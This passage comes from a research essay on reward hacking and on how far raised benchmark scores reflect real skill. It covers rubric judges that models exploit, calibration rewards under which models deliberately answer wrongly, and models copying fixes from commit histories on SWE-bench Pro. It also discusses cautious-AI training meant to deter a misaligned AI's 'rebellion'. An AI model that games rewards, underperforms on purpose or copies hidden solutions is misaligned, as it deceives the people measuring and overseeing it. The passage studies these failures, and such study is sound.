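The same rise and fall in quality appears in many other settings. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls the pattern remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it even in methods that train a model directly on people's preferences between answers, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these results, which used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. Correcting for the length of answers didn't stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

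The 2022 experiments gave no clean formula for how the results depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) supply one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. The attainable gain in quality grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the allowed KL divergence. Once *K* exceeds about log *M*, the data can't support any further gain, and more optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

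The explanation resembles the best-of-100 calculation. Aouad and colleagues treat answers as independent draws from a normal distribution, and comparisons as information about which draws are high. The highest of *M* such draws increases only with the square root of log *M*. In their experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters supplied up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

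If the same formula applies to arguments, expert data will have sharply diminishing returns. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 10,000 would raise the attainable gain by only about 15%. To double that gain, a developer would have to raise the number of comparisons to its fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million. But the formula only covers adding more feedback of the same kind, so better feedback could still produce larger gains.

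### Rubrics and judge models as rewards

Developers now often use rubrics to train models on questions without a single right answer. A judge model checks each answer against the rubric's criteria, as in *MoReBench*, and the reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this method at the data company Scale AI by training a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and scientific questions. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B.

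Three leading models then applied the same rubrics to the same answers, so any difference in reward had to come from the judges. At regular intervals, the researchers measured how often all three models rejected the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit.

| Field | Rejected credits, weak judge | Rejected credits, stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
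| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training, most of the new credit the weak judge gave was unearned. Results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, confirmed the damage. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

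The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but both judges made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. They gave credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, that implied a required point without stating it, or that were merely on the right topic. If a criterion for objections was "identifies the hidden premise and shows that it is false", such a judge might give full credit to an objection that only identifies the premise.

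The rubrics were also incomplete, which the stronger judge did not fix. In the medical run with that judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers improved by 1.07 in completeness but got worse in factual correctness (by 0.85), relevance (1.10) and conciseness (2.91).

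About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to checking that its claims were true or that it avoided unwanted content. It's easy to list what a good answer should mention but hard to list every way it could mislead. The results resemble the division of effort in the economic model, since adding material probably takes less effort than getting it right. But Mahmoud and colleagues stress that their evidence on this point is correlational. They also ran each configuration only once and relied on other AI models for the final verdict.

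*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same rise and fall. The gap between the training score and independently measured quality grew from 29% to as much as 44% on a hard version of HealthBench. On ResearchQA, a test of answers to research questions, quality fell 22 points from its peak. *Rubric Dropout* points out that a merely biased judge would shift the quality curve by a constant but couldn't make it fall while the training score rose.

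The judge's errors must therefore depend on what is in the answer. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a judge's score into true quality, bias and noise. The bias rewards features such as length or flattery, and reward hacking occurs when training increases the bias while true quality stops improving. Noise can decide which of 100 candidates wins, but it differs each time, so a model can't learn to produce it and the best-of-100 calculation no longer applies. A long training run can exploit a bias repeatedly because the bias stays the same.

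### When optimising a score still helps

These experiments don't support the pessimistic reading of Goodhart's law, that a benchmark is worthless once developers aim at it. The gold score in the 2022 experiments rose before it fell, and with the stronger judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the panel's rubric score rose together with the training score. That study also partly supports the pessimistic reading, since the same runs still produced answers that the panel liked less when it set the rubrics aside.

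Mild optimisation, such as picking the best of ten prompts or training briefly, is usually safer because it is more likely to stay on the rising part of the curve. More comparison data moves the peak further out, and so does retraining the reward model on fresh feedback, though the survey of reward hacking reports diminishing gains from retraining. To know when to stop, the developer needs a measure of quality other than the training score. In all four of the main rubric runs, the training judge's score reached its maximum at or near the end, even where the panel's score had peaked much earlier.

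Even intense selection on a score does no harm if the score's errors are small, light-tailed and unrelated to anything a model can learn. Disagreements between careful experts may be partly of this kind, and averaging several experts' ratings would reduce them. The consistent biases of a single judge model are more dangerous. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training, which removes some of the errors a model could exploit.

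Finally, a target works better if shortcuts take more effort than the skill. If the earlier example were reversed, so that the shortcut took three times as much effort as the skill, three quarters of the gain would be real. A better judge makes shortcuts harder by giving no credit for half-met criteria. But shortcuts can also become easier, because once one developer has found one, others can copy it with little effort.

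Nobody has measured how much training it takes to improve a model's judgement of arguments. If models already have much of the ability, as *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* suggests, it may take little training to bring out. Learning to recognise machine-written prose probably takes little training too.

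## What training on expert ratings and probability scores has produced

Researchers have trained models directly on expert ratings of arguments and on scores for stated probabilities, both of which are measures of reasoning quality. Both kinds of training improved results on material the models had not seen, generally most on material similar to the training data. None of the experiments tested whether a model became better at reasoning about a question that has no answer key.

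### A judge trained on expert ratings

Models usually reason in writing before they rate an LMCA objection, and researchers average several attempts. Training a model to do this by example is hard because the experts supplied ratings but few explanations, and writing out good reasoning for every objection would take them much longer than rating it. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* avoided this problem by asking Qwen 3.6-27B for a single digit from 0 to 9. A language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next, so the paper used the average of the ten digits, weighted by their probabilities, as the rating. If the model gave 6 a probability of 50%, and gave 7 and 8 25% each, its rating would be 6.75. Before training, this model's ranking error was only slightly higher with a single digit (0.108) than with written reasoning (0.100).

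Training on the average alone would have let a model rate a middling objection correctly by splitting its probability between 0 and 9. The researchers instead trained the model towards a bell curve centred on the expert's rating, so the penalty for misplaced probability was small on neighbouring digits and large on distant ones. After three epochs (passes through the training data), the model had closed about half the gap between its original error and that of Claude Opus 4.8, which, unlike the trained model, reasoned in writing. It often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model.

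Three epochs of training were too few. When the researchers trained for twelve epochs, using one of their five splits of the data, the ranking error on held-out objections fell by about half.

| Held-out objections | Before training | After 3 epochs | After 12 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English originals | 0.1106 | 0.0758 | 0.0532 |
| Mandarin translations | 0.0980 | 0.0835 | 0.0547 |

The longer run used only 262 training objections, against 343 in the shorter one, because the researchers set some aside for validation. By the end, the model reproduced its training ratings almost perfectly. Its error on new objections also kept falling, although a fit that close often means that a model has memorised its examples and will do worse on new ones. This is a large gain from very little data, but the researchers tried the longer run on only one of the five divisions.

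Most of the improvement came from recognising bad objections. One test set contained 100 objections that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, 58 written by models and 42 by people. Before training, the model gave 29% of the machine-written ones and 10% of the human-written ones a rating of 0.9 or higher. After training, it rated none of them that high. That would be useful for filtering out bad arguments, but it is weaker evidence that the model can tell a decent objection from an excellent one.

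### What the rewording checks exclude

The model could have achieved much of this by learning to distrust machine-written prose. To test for that, the researchers reworded the objections and translated them into Mandarin. The trained model kept its advantage over the original on the reworded texts, so memorised phrases can't explain the gain. On the Mandarin texts, the trained model did worse than the original in two of the five divisions after three epochs. With longer training, the error on the translations fell by 44%, nearly as much as the 52% in English.

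It is less clear that the checks rule out style. Rewording an objection barely changed its rating, either before or after training. Style may have little effect on the model's ratings, or the rewording may have left the relevant features of the style in place, in which case the check couldn't detect a model that had learned to give objections with those features lower ratings. Nor does this stability show that the ratings are accurate, since many of the original model's ratings were badly wrong.

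Some cues would survive both rewording and translation. For example, a weak machine-written objection might contain a list of loosely related worries, or a claim that the position ignores the issue's complexity. A model that learned to give low ratings to objections with these patterns would usually be right on this dataset, in either language. It would do worst on good machine-written objections that share the patterns, and the researchers don't report separate results for those.

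The held-out objections reflect Emery Cooper's tastes as much as the training objections do. Cooper and colleagues had several people independently rate some objections, and testing the judge on those would show whether training moved it towards the raters' shared judgement or only towards Cooper's.

Nobody has tested whether the trained model argues any better. The researchers expect that a model rewarded by this judge for its arguments would exploit the judge's weaknesses. The judge let through none of the 100 bad objections in the test, but this offers limited protection because it is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. A model in reinforcement learning might write many thousands of objections and receive a reward for each bad one that got through.

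### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Expert ratings are scarce, but questions with known answers are plentiful. A developer can use such questions to train a model to state how likely it is to be right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains how ordinary training works against this.

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average if it answers and none if it abstains, so guessing raises its expected score however small *p* is. Even a random guess at somebody's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

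If two models know the same things, the one that always guesses scores higher than the one that admits its uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its grading guide suggested that "I don't know" might score below a fair answer containing invented facts. A developer who tries to raise scores on these benchmarks is therefore selecting for models that guess.

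The remedy proposed in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" is to state a confidence target in the instructions. With a target of *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If *p* is the probability that the model's answer is correct, the expected score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. If the target is 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% sure has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 if it answers, so it should abstain. A model that is 95% sure has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so it should answer.

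Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to use this scoring. They doubt that more tests for invented facts would help much while the main leaderboards still reward guessing.

### Proper scoring rules

A test can also require a probability and score it directly. A scoring rule is proper if a model gets its best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. The Brier score, or average squared error, is proper. If the true chance is *p* and the model states *q*, the expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *q* = *p*. Absolute error is not proper, because a model with a 70% chance of being right has an expected error of 0.42 if it states 70% but only 0.30 if it states 100%. Training on absolute error would therefore teach such a model to overstate its confidence.

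The Brier score also rewards a model for knowing which of its answers are doubtful. Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time:

- The first always states 70%. It is perfectly calibrated, and its score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.
- The second states 90% on half the questions and 50% on the other half, and is right that often in each half. It is also perfectly calibrated, but its score is (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.17.

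The second model has the lower, and therefore better, score, although the two would score equally on a measure of calibration alone. The second model is also more useful, because its user knows which half of the answers to check.

### Training with a calibration reward

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) used the Brier score in reinforcement learning. The model reasons about a question, answers it, analyses its uncertainty and then outputs a confidence *q*. The reward is one point for a correct answer, minus the squared error of the confidence. A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)², and a wrong one earns −*q*².

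The reward must include the point for correctness. With the squared error alone, a model that accurately states a 70% chance of being right earns −0.21 on average, while one that deliberately answers wrongly and states 0% earns 0, the highest possible reward. With the point included, a calibrated model with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average. This rises with *p*, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and accurately stating its probability.

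The balance between the two parts matters too. If the squared error counted double, the expected reward would be *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is negative whenever *p* is between 0 and 50%. The model would then do better by deliberately answering its harder questions wrongly. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking. It reports that models learned to do this on some questions in realistic datasets when it increased their reward, and that rewards designed to prevent it worked.

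Tan and colleagues also prove that such rewards are closely related to confidence targets. Suppose the target *t* in Kalai and colleagues' exam is drawn at random with density 2(1 − *t*), which favors low targets, and the model counts as answering whenever its stated confidence is above *t*. Its average score is then exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues used, so training on that reward is like giving the model the exam at every possible target.

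Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They tested it on ordinary questions of this type and on six other tests of mathematics, science, common sense and general knowledge. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

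| Training | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness had the calibration error expected of a model that always reports 100% confidence. It was right 63% of the time on the training task and 54% of the time on the other tests, so constant certainty would produce gaps of 37 and 46 points between confidence and accuracy. Rewarding correct answers alone made calibration on unfamiliar tests worse than it had been before any training, which supports Kalai and colleagues' argument.

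The calibration reward nearly eliminated calibration error on the training task, but a model could have done much of this by learning its average accuracy and stating it as its confidence in every answer. The Brier score fell from 0.37 for the correctness-only model to 0.21. A model that was right 62% of the time and always stated 62% would have scored about 0.235. Such a model would therefore achieve most of the improvement, and only the rest required distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

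The model learned, to some degree, to give correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones. When one correct and one incorrect answer were compared at random, the correct one had the higher confidence about 69% of the time on the training task and 68% on average on unfamiliar tests, where chance would give 50%. This ability carried over almost completely, but the match between the model's overall confidence and its accuracy did not. On unfamiliar tests, its stated confidence still missed its actual accuracy by 21 points on average, which Damani and colleagues acknowledge is high.

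Training on mathematics carried over less well. The same measure fell from 67% on mathematics to 60% on five other tests, and the calibration error rose from 0.10 to 0.25. A variant that first copied 500 written examples of uncertainty analysis had a calibration error of only 0.18 on the other tests. But its accuracy there was 43.8%, down from 47.8% before any training, so someone who compared the models only on calibration would have chosen the less accurate one.

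Most of the gain came from the reward, and less from the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues prompted the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error on the original task fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they stopped the calibration-trained model from writing its analysis, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below 0.34. This is good evidence that training changed the model in ways prompting could not.

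### Repeating the result on other models

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained three models on mathematics with the same calibration reward and with their own modified version of it. They tested the models on more mathematics problems, including difficult competition questions, and on six tests of reasoning and factual knowledge. Each cell below gives accuracy on mathematics, then calibration error on the six tests.

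| Model | Correctness reward | Damani and colleagues' reward | Lee and Lee's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9%, 0.50 | 54.8%, 0.20 | 56.5%, 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6%, 0.48 | 66.0%, 0.22 | 66.1%, 0.17 |
| Llama-8B | 59.5%, 0.53 | 52.1%, 0.28 | 56.7%, 0.19 |

Calibration improved in all three models, so the improvement is unlikely to be a quirk of one. However, Damani and colleagues' reward lowered accuracy on mathematics by 0.6 to 7.4 points compared with the correctness reward. This is consistent with their proof that the reward favours accurate answers, because the proof concerns the best possible behaviour under the reward, which a small model with limited training may not reach.

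Lee and Lee's version asks the model how confident it is in its reasoning as well as in its answer. If the answer is wrong, the model loses points for being confident in the reasoning. If the answer is right, it loses points for any gap between the two confidences. Lee and Lee hope this discourages confident answers based on bad reasoning. However, the reward depends only on the final answer and the two stated confidences, so the model loses no points for flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer if both confidences are high.

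The extra penalties also change which stated confidence earns the highest expected reward. If each had the same weight as the Brier term, a model with a 70% chance of being right would do best by stating about 58%. Part of the improvement on unfamiliar tests may therefore come from a general push towards lower confidence, which helps where models are overconfident and would hurt where they are not. Tan and colleagues found a similar effect even among rewards that encourage honest probabilities. Some of these rewards penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, and models trained on them tended to err towards underconfidence.

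### Using LMCA to check for side effects

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* aimed to make models cautious with money, computing power and other resources, and used LMCA only to check for side effects. The rationale was that a misaligned but cautious AI might accept a modest, reliable payment for cooperating with people instead of gambling on a rebellion. The ideal agent would be cautious enough to take a guaranteed $40 over a coin flip for $100, but not so cautious that it would take a guaranteed $5 over a 75% chance of $600.

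They described this character in a short list of first-person statements, such as "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control". One copy of the model, the teacher, had the list in its system prompt. Another copy, the student, answered 960 open-ended questions about uncertain decisions without seeing the list, and training made its answers more like those the teacher would give. The researchers repeated this with twelve versions of the list on each of four models. The main test presented a menu of gambles with numerical probabilities, and none of the training questions had that format.

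The training worked much better on Google's Gemma models than on the Qwen models. With the best version of the list, Gemma-4-31B chose the suitably cautious gamble 14% of the time early in training and 91% at the end, while Qwen3.8-27B went from 19% to 39%.

Training a model to be cautious could plausibly have damaged its judgement in other areas, so the researchers had the Gemma models rate 747 LMCA objections. The figures below are weighted average errors, measured against the expert's ratings, so lower is better.

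| Model | Before training (95% interval) | Twelve cautious versions | Unrelated character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.355 (0.339–0.372) | 0.341–0.357 | 0.378 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.318 (0.301–0.335) | 0.310–0.324 | 0.347 |

All the cautious versions scored within the original model's range of uncertainty. The last column shows a control, for which the researchers trained each model to have the character of someone who looks after a small-town mineral collection. These versions were slightly worse at rating objections, so the test can apparently detect damage of about 0.02 or 0.03, and would probably have detected damage of that size from the training in caution. The difference is small, though, and the control models' uncertainty ranges overlap with those of the originals.

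This result is easier to trust than a similar result from a model trained on LMCA, for two reasons. Nobody selected or trained these models by their LMCA scores, so selection can't have inflated the scores. People also wrote all of the objections in this version of the test, so a model couldn't do well by marking down machine-written prose.

The result covers only one kind of side effect. The same training increased all four models' preference for immediate rewards over larger later ones. It also moved their attitudes in decision-theory problems somewhat away from evidential decision theory, most clearly in the smallest model. A model can therefore keep its ability to judge objections while its preferences change, and testing with LMCA alone would not have detected the change.

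### How far the gains carried

The judge's improvement in English carried over to Mandarin, but the translated objections made the same points about the same kinds of positions. Calibration training was tested on less similar material, with new subjects and question formats. Across both studies, models trained with the calibration reward had 47% to 60% less calibration error on unfamiliar tests than models trained only for correctness. The effect is substantial and fairly consistent, but all of those tests had answer keys.

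Nobody can calculate a model's calibration on questions about consciousness or the long-run effects of AI, because nobody knows the right answers. Consistency is easier to check. Damani and colleagues asked their model the same question several times and added up its confidence in the different answers. Only one answer could be right, so the total should not have exceeded 100%. The totals were close to 100% on the training task. On unfamiliar tests they were often higher, though less so than for the model trained only on correctness. Running ACCoRD, the consistency test in the Conceptual Reasoning Index, before and after calibration training would show whether any of the improvement carries over to conceptual questions.

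In the calibration and risk-aversion studies, models learned which way to adjust better than how much to adjust. On new tests, the calibrated model could still tell which of its answers were doubtful, but its overall confidence was wrong. The most cautious Gemma-4-31B model did very well on the menus of gambles, but when asked to divide a budget between a safe option and a gamble, it never put anything into the gamble, although the right share was usually about 13%. The judge's main measure, ranking error, can't show whether its ratings are too high or too low overall, because it depends only on their order.

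Combining the two training signals could also create a new shortcut. The judge had no control over the objections it rated, so it could improve only by predicting the expert better. If a developer instead rewarded a model for writing an objection and predicting the expert's rating of it, a deliberately worthless objection would be the easiest to predict, just as a deliberately wrong answer is the easiest to be calibrated about. The reward would have to include enough credit for the objection's quality to make a serious attempt worthwhile, and experts or a judge that the model could not easily fool would have to assess that quality.

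## What public mathematics and coding benchmarks show about raised scores

Developers have probably worked harder to raise scores on public mathematics and coding benchmarks than on any others. Answers in these fields are easy to check, and companies report the scores with their major releases. The gains have mostly held up on new problems of the same kind. It is less clear how far they carry over to other subjects. In real work, people often reject output that passes the tests.

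### New problems of the same kind

A simple way to check a raised score is to test models on new problems written in the style of the old ones. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K, the set of school word problems, and called its version GSM1k. Several families of models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models did about equally well on both. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes many classic science, mathematics and coding tests as saturated, although GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly got one GSM8K question wrong, something of a trick question that people also get wrong.

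SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is an issue, such as a bug report, that programmers have already resolved. The model is given the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. It succeeds if the changed code passes hidden tests, some of which check that the patch resolves the issue and others that it breaks nothing else. OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of the tasks and in 2024 published 500 that they considered sound, under the name SWE-bench Verified.

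By February 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious defects in 59.4%:

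- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details of the solution that the task left open.
- In 18.8%, the tests also checked for features that the task never mentioned.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

In one task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the issue. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails.

About 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, are defective. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%. At 80.9%, little was left to gain through better programming, so a developer who kept raising the score would increasingly have selected for models that had information about what the hidden tests required.

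Contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, is hard to avoid on this benchmark because the projects and their fixes are public. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task over 15 turns, varying its approach. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash recited the fix for one task when given only the task's identifier, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment in the original code word for word.

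GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. While working on one of them, it recalled that a later version of the software had a certain parameter, which the hidden tests required but the issue didn't specify. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had gained in the previous six months. The model may have solved some of them without relying on memory, and evidence that it remembers some tasks doesn't show how much of its score depends on them. OpenAI nonetheless concluded that gains on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful gains in programming ability. It stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

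Scale AI introduced SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025 as a harder test built from code that models had not yet seen. The same four models led on this benchmark and the older one, but they scored much lower on SWE-Bench Pro. Because its tasks were harder, the drop can't show how much memorisation had helped on the older benchmark.

The best score on the 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a second audit, in which an automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Engineers working separately, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post, reports an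 independent audit of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

Broken tasks can't explain most of the rise, however. The score rose from 23.3%, or about 170 tasks, to 80.3%, or about 587. If 200 tasks are broken, 531 are sound. Even if the later model passed all 200 broken tasks, it must also have passed about 387 sound ones, or 73%. The earlier model passed at most 170 sound tasks, or 32%. Using the engineers' higher count of broken tasks, the pass rate on sound tasks still rose from at most 35% to at least 70%.

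The leading model passed at least 56 broken tasks (587 minus 531). Some of these may have had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. In others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or memorized it in training.

This calculation also can't detect copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models were copying solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past code changes. A model can do this without having memorised anything. Reinforcement learning in such an environment would teach the model to look for the existing solution.

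### FrontierMath before and after its correction

FrontierMath consists of several hundred original problems by expert mathematicians, and a typical one takes a researcher in the right field several hours. The hardest problems are in Tier 4. Epoch AI keeps nearly all the problems private, which makes accidental contamination much less likely, but many contained errors. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, which estimated how high scores could go, cautiously assumed errors in 10% of the problems, although Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. A 2026 audit found errors in 42%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the June 2026 version corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and dropped 12 more.

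Errors like these can go unnoticed for a long time because, when no model's answer matches the answer key, people may reasonably conclude that the problem is very hard. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records one public problem that Epoch had misstated and that several models had correctly solved as written.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that correcting the benchmark's errors generally raised scores and left the ranking of models much the same. Overall, the errors had made models look less capable than they were. They also make it harder to measure progress across the two versions. In Tier 4, 19 of the 50 problems had errors. If a model could never get credit for those, the highest possible score was 62%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% on the old version was already about three fifths of that. Claude Fable 5 later scored 88% on the corrected version, but part of that 50-point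 difference probably comes from the correction.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has access to many of its problems and solutions, which could give its models an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* checks for this directly by comparing GPT-5.4 Pro's results on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with its results on problems whose solutions Epoch had held back.

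| | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch held them back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and they point in opposite directions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a similar earlier result, in which GPT-5 Pro solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, including five that OpenAI had never seen. These samples are too small to rule out a modest advantage, and OpenAI had the text of every problem in Tiers 1–3. Still, OpenAI's models did not need access to the solutions to do well.

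A model can also solve a new problem more easily than its author intended. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a FrontierMath Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently because it found a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author hadn't known about the paper. FrontierMath allows models to look up papers, so the solution was fair, and finding relevant papers is a useful skill. But the solution is weaker evidence of the mathematical reasoning that the problem was meant to require.

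By September 2026, AIs had almost no room left to improve on Tier 4, where OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98%. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, then tested Astra and four other AIs on 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Bloom chose them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. The AIs had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%.

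Open problems have no solution for a model to memorise, and a computer checks each proof, so a wrong solution could count only if the conjecture was mistranslated into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* states that 50 of the translations came from an existing Google project and that AI produced the other 18, which might contain mistakes. If Astra's two solutions are right, it can solve some problems that nobody had solved before. But Astra's score also shows how much of mathematics is missing from another benchmark, on which it is nearly perfect.

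Results on problems between these extremes are more encouraging. The Scientific American report *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) describes the second round of First Proof, which tested AI on ten research-level problems. The best model got six or seven basically right. Only four models took part, ChatGPT-5.5 Pro and three built by university groups. Paid experts spent two days at Harvard reviewing the answers. They judged whole proofs instead of checking final answers against a key, which is closer to how experts rate arguments in LMCA. Unlike mathematicians judging proofs, however, philosophers have no agreed standard for what counts as a good argument.

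### From mathematics to other subjects

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) examined more than 20 open models trained to reason. For most of the models that did well at mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other areas, including science questions, planning and following instructions.

Models from different developers differ in many ways, so the researchers also trained versions of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. Reinforcement learning generally improved results in other areas as well, while fine-tuning on written solutions often made them worse. Fine-tuning also changed the model's internal representations and word choice much more. Whether a gain in mathematics carries over to other areas therefore seems to depend on the training method. These experiments didn't include anything like rating a philosophical argument, and Damani and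 colleagues' calibration training on mathematics carried over only partly to other tests.

Cooper and colleagues made the most direct comparison for conceptual reasoning by testing models on LMCA with and without extended "thinking". Companies train this thinking largely on mathematics and code. The table gives the ranking errors (lower is better) for the six pairs in which both results came from the same model.

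| Model | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.146 | 0.135 |

The improvements and losses average out to exactly zero. In four further pairs of closely related models, thinking lowered the average error by only 0.003, and each single result has an uncertainty of about 0.02. These figures show no sign of a large benefit, although comparing the results objection by objection would be more sensitive, since both versions of a model rated the same material.

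Cooper and colleagues didn't test their guess that training on mathematics and code had not carried over. Another explanation is that the models reasoned in both conditions. Even with thinking switched off, they worked through an objection in writing before rating it, as Claude Opus 4 did when it misjudged the objection about Aunt Dahlia. Thinking may add little if the model writes out most of the useful reasoning in its answer anyway.

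Other results in the same dataset suggest that some of the training did carry over. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o3 within days of each other in April 2025, but had trained only o3 to reason at length. On LMCA, o3 had an error of 0.094 and GPT-4.1 had 0.127. Their smaller counterparts, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 mini, had 0.104 and 0.128. The models may differ in other ways that explain these gaps. Still, the comparison with thinking switched on and off can't settle whether the training carried over, because switching thinking off removes the extra reasoning but leaves in place whatever else the model learned from training on mathematics and code.

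In the later comparison in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.8's error from 0.065 to 0.050. This seems to contradict the first comparison because "without reasoning" had a stricter meaning here. The model had to give a number immediately, without writing anything first. The small preliminary test compared the average of eight such numbers with three ratings that followed written reasoning. It shows that reasoning in writing helps Opus 4.8 judge objections, but not that newer models benefit more from extended thinking than the models of 2025 did.

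Testing the explanation that Cooper and colleagues suggested would require training a model with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code alone, and running LMCA before and after training. Huan and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-14B had roughly this design, so researchers would mostly need to add LMCA to its evaluations.

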